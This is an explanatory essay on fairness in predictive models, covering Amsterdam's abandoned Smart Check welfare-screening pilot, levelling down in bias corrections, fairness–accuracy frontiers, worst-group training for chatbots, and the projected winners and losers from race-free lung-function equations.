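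When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find more errors among them. It hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

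Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The model gave each application a score, and the city sent those above 0.56 for investigation.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also far from typical, since more than half were labeled "investigation worthy," whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

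A mismatch of that size can make a score very misleading. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating, compared with 7% of real applications, and the two datasets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by the real odds of 0.07 to 0.93 gives odds of 0.096, or a risk of about 9%. On those assumptions, most of the people a city investigated would not have made a serious error, even if the city believed that each of them probably had.

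### Four ways to count the wrongly flagged

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Share of whom | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged | Everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | People not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | People the model flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

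Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the last, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

Wrongly flagged applicants made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of those not worth investigating, so about 40% of the group was not worth investigating and the other 60% had the "worthy" label. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 47% with the label. Because these rates differ, the impossibility results mean that an imperfect model can't equalise every measure.

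The city decided to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. This choice follows the decision tree in the City of Amsterdam's handbook, a series of questions for choosing a measure. One question is whether an intervention helps or punishes people. If it punishes them, the developer should look at false positives, and if the concern is with everyone in the group, divide them by the group's size. The city reasoned that needless investigations are harmful, so the groups should face them at the same rate. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

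The city's choice of what to equalise determined which group would bear the burden of the correction. Equalising the share of applicants wrongly flagged meant fewer mistaken investigations of non-Dutch applicants relative to Dutch ones. If the city had equalised the reliability of its flags instead, it would have had to flag Dutch applicants more cautiously, and the correction would have favoured them.

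The city's measure can be equal for two groups even when blameless applicants in one group are more likely to be flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were blameless according to the labels. Someone with a good application would probably care more about that chance than about the group average.

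However, the measure is easier to calculate than a false positive rate, as the City of Amsterdam mentions. Investigators usually learn the truth only about people they investigate. The city can count its mistaken flags and divide them by the size of the group, but to calculate a false positive rate it would also have to find out how many of the people it didn't investigate were blameless.

### What the reweighting did

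In May 2022 the city found that the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The city reweighted the training data by nationality. Suppose the data contain 100 Western cases, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them worth investigating. The developer can give the Western cases worth investigating a weight of 1.25 and the other Western cases 0.83, then reverse the two weights for non-Western cases. Each group now counts as 50 cases worth investigating and 50 others, so neither nationality nor a feature that is only a proxy for it helps to predict the label. These weights are illustrative, but the city adjusted all four kinds of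 case in the same directions.

The reweighting corrected an error if investigators had been too quick to label non-Western applicants "worthy". If the labels were right, the city was refusing to act on a real difference between groups. Developers who follow the handbook's decision tree consider whether they trust their labels before they choose a measure of error, and the city had reasons to doubt its own.

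On the test data, the reweighting worked as intended: Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew substantially, and men remained as exposed as before.

The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the difference. This is probably because reducing the influence of some features increases the influence of others, and parents may happen to score high on those. The city didn't notice, because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

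Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of something like this in a letter. He argued that a model that is fair to migrants on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Multicalibration is meant for such overlapping groups, but the city had little data for it. Splitting 3,400 cases by sex, nationality and parenthood leaves an average of 425 in each combination, or about 42 in each of ten score bands. With so few cases, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 8 percentage points.

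### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city had tested both versions on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its checks had no consequences for the applicants. In 2023 it tried the reweighted model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

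Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

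Welfare recipients had asked the city to stop much earlier. The Participation Council, a committee of recipients and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was "disproportionate". Amnesty International now wants governments to give up such systems entirely (van Trigt, 2026).

Stopping the pilot also left some people worse off than others, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that the choice was "a bit like no decision". That seems right, although a process that flags about 7% of people exposes fewer of them to its bias than one that flags more.

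### Why the bias reversed

The reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally in the earlier test. If the city used the same model in the pilot, then something else must have changed, and excessive reweighting doesn't explain the result. Reweighting is an even weaker explanation for the result on sex, because the city had made no correction for sex and men were still at a disadvantage after the reweighting.

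The correction may, however, have made the nationality result easier to reverse. The first model wrongly flagged 30% more non-Dutch than Dutch applicants, a gap that might have remained after a moderate change in the data. Once the two groups were wrongly flagged equally, even a small change could make the model wrongly flag one group more than the other. To separate the effect of the correction from that of the change in data, the city could also score the pilot's applications with the original model. It still wouldn't know whether the people flagged only by that model were wrongly flagged unless it investigated them too.

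A fall in the number of Dutch applicants with serious errors could alone have reversed the bias, without any change in how the model treated applicants. The share of a group wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. For Dutch applicants in the first model, that was 34.58% × 39.60%, or 13.7%. If the model had still flagged 34.58% of them but half of those flags had been wrong, the figure would have been 17.3%, almost the same as the original figure for non-Dutch applicants.

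The investigators may also have changed their standard, since they were reviewing cases for research in the earlier test and handling real ones in the pilot. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, as the caseworkers did. If investigators cleared members of those groups more readily, both the caseworkers and the model would appear to have flagged too many of them.

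Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. It considers the reversal harder to explain. But a low threshold could have contributed to the reversal too if the groups' scores were spread differently. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.56 the model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch and 8% of non-Dutch applicants, and that many of those Dutch applicants score just above the threshold. Raising it to 0.65 might lower the rates to 4% and 5%, which would reverse the bias again.

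Chance is also a serious possibility, at least for the difference in wrongful flags between men and women. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from each sex and the model wrongly flagged 112 of 800 men and 137 of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. Two groups with identical underlying rates would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve. A 22% gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men. The low threshold explains the rise in the total number of flags much better than chance does.

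A change in the applicants or in the investigators' judgements seems more likely than a fault in the reweighting, but the published data aren't enough to be sure. The city released counts for only one trait at a time, at one threshold, so outsiders can't examine the scores or look at, say, Dutch women separately. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its own bias report.

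The accounts disagree about what happened in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare the model to.

The 30% gap the city found in the earlier test matches the published figures for the first model. Those figures imply that about half of the test applications were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. Either the test applications were unusual or the experts who reviewed them used a much looser standard, and either way the test was a poor guide to live use.

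### Whether one gap must widen when another narrows

Lighthouse Reports compares the search for fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another. The impossibility results don't support a claim this strong. They rule out closing every gap completely, but not narrowing all of them.

In a hypothetical example, groups X and Y each have 1,000 people, with 300 worth investigating in X and 200 in Y. The model flags 400 people in X, 200 of them wrongly, and 200 in Y, 80 of them wrongly. The agency then raises the threshold for flagging people in X, which removes 100 flags, 70 of them wrong.

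| | X before | X after | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, share of group | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of group | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| Missed, among those worth investigating | 33% | 43% | 40% |

Every gap narrows, although the agency hasn't improved its model. This works because X had more flags and they were less reliable. In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants also had more flags, but theirs were more reliable, so raising the threshold for flagging them would normally widen the gap in reliability. The whack-a-mole comparison therefore describes Amsterdam's choice well, but it doesn't apply to every case.

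A more accurate model could also have narrowed the gaps between groups in Amsterdam. Halving both the wrongful flags and the missed cases in each group would have reduced the gap in the share flagged from 18.5 points to 15.6, in the share wrongly flagged from 4 to 2, in false positive rates from 18 to 9, and in reliability from 6.3 to 1.1.

Lighthouse Reports also call it unavoidable that helping one group can hurt another, citing the parents as an example. With a fixed number of investigations, someone must replace each person the correction removes, but that person need not be a parent, or blameless. The city could have checked the effect on parents before the pilot, since it held the data and later calculated the figures when the journalists asked.

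## Avoiding corrections that make every group worse off

When a correction takes a discount or a place from one group, the other group usually gets it. But a developer can also close a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down.

In the price example, where group A pays 100 and group B pays 140, the firm could close the gap by charging A 140 as well. Its income would rise to 140,000 against costs of 108,000. B's members would still overpay by 8,000 in total, A's members would now overpay by 24,000, and the firm would keep the combined 32,000. Charging A 110 and B 100 would also make A worse off, but A's extra payments would fund B's lower price.

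The gap is zero whether everyone pays 108 or everyone pays 140, so a regulator who looks only at the gap can't distinguish the two cases. A rule that premiums may not exceed claims would exclude 140. Medical predictions are not subject to a comparable budget constraint, so the same mistake is harder to notice.

### How software closes a gap

A firm would have to choose a price of 140 deliberately, but fairness software can do the equivalent without anyone asking for it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers in Black patients than in White ones. The developer starts by flagging more of the borderline Black patients. That catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for scans, until the developer decides there are too many false alarms. If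 a gap remains, the software can still close it by clearing some White patients it had flagged. This leaves more White patients with undetected cancers and helps no Black patients.

Correction software can make groups worse off because it is programmed to equalise the share of cancers caught while making as few errors as possible. Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system catches 70 of them among Black patients and 80 among White patients. The software can close the gap by catching more cancers among Black patients or fewer among White patients.

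| Way to close the gap | Cancers caught | False alarms | Total errors | Harm if a missed cancer counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 20 White patients with a 50% risk | 10 fewer | 10 fewer | No change | Up by 90 |
| Flag 100 more Black patients with a 10% risk | 10 more | 90 more | Up by 80 | Down by 10 |

Clearing the White patients does not increase the total number of errors. But anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan would choose the other option. So part of the problem is that the definition of accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

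In practice, the software usually makes the group that is ahead worse off and the group that is behind better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others that, when scores are calibrated, the most accurate way to reach equality is to do both. They also ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both. This is levelling down only if the loss to the group ahead was unnecessary. The toolkits' standard reports can't show whether it was, because they give the gap between the groups but not each group's own figure.

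### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate in every group instead of equal rates, which they call a minimum rate constraint. For example, the developer might require the software to catch at least 80% of cancers in every group. Clearing more White patients does not help meet that requirement, so the software has to flag more Black patients.

They tried this on a public dataset about US incomes, in which a model predicts who earns more than $50,000. The usual equality constraint raised the share of women the model predicted to be high earners and lowered the share of men. With a floor, the women's share rose to match the men's, which didn't change. However, the floor usually gives a less accurate model for the same gap between groups. In the cancer example, it sends 90 healthy Black patients for scans, so the group the correction is meant to help bears part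 of the burden, and whoever pays for the 100 extra scans bears the rest.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea more widely. They applied the best available fairness method only to the disadvantaged group and left everyone else's predictions alone. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The share of people who received a favourable decision was 0.01 higher on average. Chen and colleagues call that marginal, and for most lenders it may be. With 10,000 applicants, though, it means 100 more loans to fund, and a clinic with only 100 care places can't offer more.

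A floor doesn't protect the group that is ahead, either. A clinic that can't afford more scans might set the floor at 75% and meet it by moving scans from White to Black patients, so that it catches 75 cancers in each group instead of 80 in White patients and 70 in Black patients. A stricter condition, *fairness without harm*, requires that a correction not raise any group's expected error. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses this condition to compare fairness methods for image models and for models that combine images and language. When the number of scans is fixed and every scan already goes to someone with a high risk, it may be impossible to satisfy both fairness without harm and the floor.

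### What happened in tests

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) looked for these losses in the medical records of about 199,000 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8 million from an insurance database and 26,000 from intensive care in Boston. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. During training, they penalised each model for giving different scores to groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Depending on the test, the penalty compared the groups' scores among all patients, among only those who had the outcome, or separately among those with and without it. They raised the penalty in ten steps.

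The penalties that took the outcome into account made predictions steadily worse within nearly every group. The penalty on differences among all patients had mixed effects, and at least once it improved predictions for the group where they were worst. In Stanford's readmission model, a patient who returned had a higher score than one who didn't only 66% of the time among Black patients, compared with 71% among White patients and 77% or more in the other groups. A fairly strong penalty raised that figure to 69% for Black patients. In another case, the penalty slightly widened the gap it was supposed to close between women and men who were readmitted.

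Pfohl and colleagues caution that their penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with methods that impose equality as a strict constraint. Nigam Shah says in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), an article about the study, "You might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody." Shah suggests that clinicians can sometimes correct the decision instead of the model. A common US calculator overestimates the risk of heart disease for East Asian patients, so doctors often use a cut-off other than the usual 7.5% when deciding whether to prescribe them statins. That spares East Asian patients unnecessary drugs without affecting anyone else.

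The diabetes model illustrates what these losses mean for patients. Adding race corrects its estimates for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients, but the clinic then screens 93% of Asian patients and only 76% of White patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate the effect of equalising these rates by screening the riskiest 85% of each group. The screening threshold would fall from 1.5% to about 1% for White patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would have a test that probably isn't worth its burdens, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would go without a test they need.

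More recent tests give conflicting results on how common levelling down is. Chen and colleagues applied eight fairness methods to 44 prediction tasks using tabular data on income, credit, reoffending, bank marketing and healthcare. They found that one group gained while the other lost, rather than everyone losing. Depending on the method, the share of favourable decisions rose strongly for the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and fell strongly for the advantaged group in 31.3% to 62.5%.

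Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of image and language models, in which fairness methods lowered results for the best-off groups without helping the others. Mittelstadt and colleagues think some of the image studies reflect poor model selection, because the researchers chose models without checking error rates on data held back from training. Pfohl and colleagues measured how well a model ranks patients, while Chen and colleagues mostly counted favourable decisions and the share of deserving people who received one. Both findings may be right, because a lender can approve more people in a group even as its model gets worse at telling good and bad risks in that group apart.

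Levelling down still happens with tabular data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a test of threshold optimisation, which adjusts each group's cut-off until true and false positive rates match across groups. Overall accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, and every subgroup lost a similar amount. The method can only use combinations of the two rates that are achievable in every group, so the group for which the model works worst limits the others.

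*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an online advertising platform that has to show important ads, such as job offers, equally to men and women. If other advertisers compete much harder for women's attention, showing women more job ads becomes expensive. The platform's cheapest way to comply is to show fewer to men, while women see as many as before. In the simulation, requiring the platform to keep the total number of these ads constant prevented this.

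Meta operates under a legal settlement that does not require it to avoid levelling down. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), outside researchers ran real ads and found that Meta's system reduced the differences the settlement measures. It also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The researchers recommend that future regulation explicitly address levelling down.

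### Telling an unavoidable trade-off from waste

Sometimes a developer can't narrow the gap between two groups' error rates without raising both. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when this happens. They plot every possible model as a point, with a Red group's error rate on one axis and a Blue group's on the other. One model beats another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap between them is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of models that no other model beats. A correction that produces a model off the frontier is wasteful, because another possible model beats it.

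In one of their examples, the only input is a positive or negative test result. The test is wrong for 25% of Red patients and 33% of Blue patients. Following the test is the best rule for each group, so neither can gain at the other's expense. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the only way to narrow the gap is to ignore the test some of the time. The gap disappears only when the decisions are no better than coin tosses, with a 50% error rate for both groups.

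If the developer does know each patient's group, it can leave Blue patients at 33% error and deliberately worsen Red patients' results until they also reach 33%. This is pure levelling down, though it does less harm than tossing coins for everyone. Liang and colleagues prove that whenever the inputs reveal the group, the group with more errors has its lowest attainable error at every point on the frontier. The developer can then choose only how much to harm the other group for the sake of equality.

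A developer can find out which situation applies in three steps.

1. Train the best possible model for group A alone and measure both groups' errors under it.
2. Do the same for group B.
3. Check which group has the lower error each time. If each group is ahead under its own best model, the inputs are balanced. If one group is ahead under both, the inputs are skewed towards it.

A correction that raises both groups' errors is wasteful when inputs are balanced, no matter how much the developer cares about equality, but it may be the only way to narrow the gap further when inputs are skewed. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), states that reducing accuracy for both groups is "justified if and only if inputs are group skewed." So someone who values a smaller gap highly enough could choose such a correction without contradiction. Whether anyone should value a smaller gap that much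 is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

Liang and colleagues ran the test on the care-score data from Obermeyer and colleagues, predicting which patients would have more than six chronic conditions. The best model for Black patients was wrong for 4.2% of them and 1.9% of White patients. The best model for White patients was wrong for 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. Both models were more accurate for White patients, so the inputs are skewed, and equalising the error rates might require increasing them for both groups.

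But equal error rates seem a doubtful aim here. Few patients are this ill, and a model that always predicts "no" is wrong for 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients because a larger share of Black patients are ill. In a second dataset, on hospital readmissions among diabetics, error rates were about 39% for both women and men under either group's best model, so there was almost no conflict between the groups.

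Better inputs can remove the conflict between equality and accuracy. If a new medical test made the data equally informative about both groups, nobody would have to accept more errors to reach equality. Instead, the developer or a funder would pay for the test.

These error rates come from samples, so chance also affects them. Liu and Molinari, in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), show how to estimate the frontier and test whether a given model lies on it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this to data in which outcomes are missing for some people, such as welfare applicants whom nobody investigated.

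### Average error or the worst group's error

Developers who agree on the frontier can still disagree about which point on it to pick. Suppose group A has 800 people, group B has 200, and the developer can choose from three models.

| | A's error | B's error | Errors among all 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 140 | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 14% | 22% | 156 | 8 points |
| Model 3 | 24% | 24% | 240 | None |

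A developer who minimises average error, as ordinary training does, picks model 1, because B is small and has little weight in the average. A developer who minimises the error of the worst-off group picks model 2, which makes 16 fewer errors in B and 32 more in A than model 1. A developer who minimises the gap between the groups picks model 3, although it is worse for both groups than model 2.

Minimising the worst group's error therefore never selects a model that increases every group's error, but it can still add many errors for the majority. In the table, A has two extra errors for every one that B avoids, and the rule would have allowed twenty. Choosing a rule for dividing the burden means deciding whether the worst-off group deserves that much priority.

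A common method of worst-group training is group distributionally robust optimisation. At each step, the software measures the error in every group, gives more weight to the group with the highest error, and updates the model. It repeats this until it can't reduce the highest error any further. If one group's outcomes depend mostly on chance, the software keeps giving that group weight and loses accuracy on other groups for very little benefit.

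Small subgroups also make it hard to tell which groups a correction helped. The 2025 audit study had about a dozen subgroups with a median size of 161 people, few enough for chance to move an observed error rate by several points. The highest of a dozen observed error rates is likely to overstate that group's true rate, and a different group may be worst after the correction. A developer who reports only the worst group's error before and after the correction therefore can't say whether any particular group gained.

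### Language models and conflicting preferences

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences face a similar choice. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 900 users prefer short answers and 100 prefer long ones. The reward model learns that users usually prefer short answers, so the chatbot gives short answers to everyone. If the developer instead maximises the satisfaction of the worse-off group and can only choose between the two styles, the chatbot gives each style half the time. The minority's chance of getting its preferred style rises from zero to 50%, the majority's falls from 100% to 50%, and the expected number of satisfied users drops from 900 to 500.

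A short answer followed by optional detail might satisfy 80% of each group, which is better for both than switching between styles at random. A chatbot with access to each user's preference could satisfy everyone. The majority's loss therefore depends on whether such a compromise exists and whether the model can distinguish between users.

*MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, proves that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently different preferences. Their method groups the people who compare answers by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. In their experiments, the minority's win rate, which measures how often the model's answers suit that group, improved by over 33% without a loss for the majority, and the average improvement was more than 16%.

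That result is encouraging, but it depends partly on the preferences tested. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones, and a review can easily be both. But if one group wants a chatbot to refuse a request and another wants it to comply, no answer will satisfy both.

Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues published *Group Robust Preference Optimization* the same year. Their method uses no separate reward model and gives more weight to the groups for which the language model has done worst so far in training. They tested it on survey answers from several countries and found better results for the worst-served countries and smaller differences between countries. The smaller differences alone wouldn't show an improvement, because a developer could also produce them by making results worse for the best-served country.

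### Whether equality can justify a loss

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against levelling down. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd, since a change that is worse for some and better for nobody doesn't seem to be an improvement in any way. In the cancer example, a strict egalitarian would have to say that something good happens when a clinic stops detecting ten White patients' cancers.

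Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. They can accept that the clinic's change is better in one respect and still reject it because the harm to patients matters far more. Larry Temkin goes further and argues that a change can be better in some way without benefiting anyone. In Temkin's view, it is bad if wicked people fare better than good ones, even if this is worse for no one. Temkin's argument supports the idea that equality has value of its own, but it doesn't establish how many missed cancers that value could outweigh.

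Another reply is that a benefit only one group enjoys can mark the others as inferior, so removing it can remove the insult even if nobody gains materially. But levelling down can also make the insult worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when it was told to desegregate them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and White residents both lost the pools, but the city had shown that it preferred closing them to letting the two groups swim together.

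Benton County, Oregon, levelled down for the opposite reason. During a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. Couples who could have married had to wait, but the delay was temporary, and the county intended it to hasten marriage rights for everyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could do something similar by delaying a model that works badly for one group, or by temporarily lowering its accuracy for the others, so that the buyer has a reason to pay for improvements. Delay seems much easier to defend, if patients have adequate care in the meantime. Everyone can see that the model isn't in use, and the group it works well for has a reason to demand better data for the other group. If a clinic instead quietly misses more cancers in White patients, those patients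 don't know they have lost anything, so they have no reason to press for improvements.

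## Counting who gains and who loses: the lung-function equations

Before correcting a model, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same people and list every decision that changes, so that those who would lose have a chance to object. The most thorough example comes from lung testing, where James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 what would happen across the United States if doctors stopped adjusting results for race. News reports such as Scientific American's *Removing Race from Tests for Lung Disease Could Benefit Millions* concentrated on the gains. But many White people could also lose money, and some Black people could lose a job or the chance to have an operation.

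### From a breath to a percentage

A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out, and how fast. FEV1 is the volume blown out in the first second, and FVC is the volume of the whole forced breath. Healthy people vary widely, so the laboratory compares the measurement with a prediction from a reference equation. The prediction is roughly what a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height would blow out.

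percentage of predicted = measured volume ÷ predicted volume × 100

Doctors usually treat 80% to 120% of the predicted value as normal. For some diagnoses they instead use the lower limit of normal, a level that 95% of healthy people exceed.

The Global Lung Function Initiative, a research collaboration, published equations in 2012 that also took race into account. In 2022 it released GLI-Global, a replacement that leaves out race and is derived from the same data. The new prediction is in effect a weighted average of the old group predictions, so it is lower than the old prediction for some groups and higher for others.

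Suppose a Black and a White patient have the same age, sex and height, and each blows 2.5 litres in the first second.

| | Old prediction | Old result | New prediction | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 3.1 litres | 81% | 3.4 litres | 74% |
| White patient | 3.6 litres | 69% | 3.4 litres | 74% |

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) bases disability payments for former service members partly on which band this percentage falls in. An FEV1 of 71% to 80% qualifies for a 10% disability rating, and 56% to 70% qualifies for a 30% rating. If no other test result affects their ratings, the Black patient goes from no rating to 10%, and the White patient drops from 30% to 10%.

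The old equations reflected a real difference in average measurements, but people dispute whether healthy lungs differ in this way. In Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*, Nirav Bhakta, a lung specialist who helped lead the working group behind the change, says doctors assumed the cause was genetic and nobody checked. A mother's nutrition in pregnancy and hazards at home or work also affect the lungs. If such harms are more common among Black people, an equation that predicts lower measurements for them treats some of the damage as normal.

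### How the researchers counted

Diao and colleagues used data on 369,077 people from five cohorts: two rounds of a US national health survey, the UK Biobank, a US study of heart disease in several ethnic groups, and the US transplant register. Their method would work for most corrections.

1. Keep each person's measurement fixed and calculate the result under both equations.
2. Apply the rules that institutions really use, such as the VA's pay bands or the fitness standard for firefighters.
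3. Record everyone whose category changes, and in which direction.
4. Weight the survey participants so that they represent the whole population.
5. Add up the changes for each group, and convert them into money where the rule sets a payment.

The national projections come from only 17,067 usable participants in the later survey round, measured between 2007 and 2012, who represent 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79, or more than 14,000 people each. Of the total of 369,077 people, 290,136 came from the UK Biobank. About 95% of them were White, and the researchers used their data mainly to test predictions.

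Under this projection, 12.5 million people, about 5% of that population, would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The table gives the net change in each group for four outcomes, followed by the gross change, which counts moves in both directions.

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or other | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonobstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million | −1.37 million | −0.30 million | −4.70 million | 9.62 million |
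| Barred from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million | −181,000 | +72,000 | −624,000 | 2.28 million |
| Moderate or severe work-related impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 | −38,000 | +41,000 | −297,000 | 1.58 million |
| Yearly VA disability pay | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion | −$0.05 billion | +$0.28 billion | +$0.81 billion | $1.94 billion |

Nonobstructive impairment means low lung volumes without the blocked airflow typical of asthma, and it often leads to more tests. It rises by 141% among Black people and falls by 69% among White people, but the White decrease involves more than twice as many people as the Black increase. The net change of −4.70 million doesn't show that about 2.5 million people gain the finding and 7.2 million lose it.

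The new equation doesn't affect all white people the same way either. About 2 million more of them would count as having *obstructive* impairment, which depends on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. The new equation raises the lower limit of normal for that ratio for most groups.

All these figures assume that everyone takes the test. Diao told Harvard Public Health that most people never will, and that many of those barred from firefighting don't intend to become firefighters. The firefighting projection covers adults whose work has exposed them to dust or fumes, while the country has only about a million active firefighters.

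### The payments don't cancel

In the insurance example, one group's price cut had to equal what other customers or the firm paid. Disability payments don't have to balance this way, because the VA pays whatever its schedule requires. The projected increases total $1.38 billion a year and the decreases $0.57 billion, so taxpayers would pay a net $0.81 billion more each year. The 95% range runs from a saving of $42 million to a cost of $1.65 billion.

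The individual amounts are more informative than the totals. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain, and 150,000 White veterans would lose.

| Change in yearly pay | Share of Black veterans who gain | Share of White veterans who lose |
|---|---|---|
| $1,991 | 37.0% | 28.8% |
| $4,110 | 41.1% | 71.2% |
| $9,740 | 19.0% | None |
| $27,600 | 2.9% | None |

The average gain is therefore about $5,080 and the average loss about $3,500. White veterans' total pay falls by only about 1% because there are so many more of them, while Black veterans' pay rises by 17%. Yet most of the White veterans whose pay is cut lose over $4,000 a year.

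Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the VA has questioned these estimates and expects a smaller effect, but gives no figures. There is good reason to share this doubt. If $1.10 billion is a 17.1% rise, Black veterans must already receive about $6.4 billion a year for lung conditions, and the same calculation gives about $46 billion for White veterans. Diao and colleagues put the $1.94 billion at just under 2% of all VA disability spending, so the total is about $100 billion, and these payments would take up about half of it. Lung conditions can hardly account for that much, since they make up less than 5% of the disabilities the VA compensates.

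The likely explanation is that the researchers applied the pay schedule to every veteran in the survey, whereas the VA pays only those who claim for a condition linked to their service. The schedule's criteria are also easy to meet. A ratio of FEV1 to FVC between 0.71 and 0.80 earns a 10% rating. The median in the survey was 0.82, and a quarter of participants were at about 0.77 or below, so a large minority would qualify for payment on that ratio alone. The direction of the projected changes is much more trustworthy than the projected amounts, which run into the billions.

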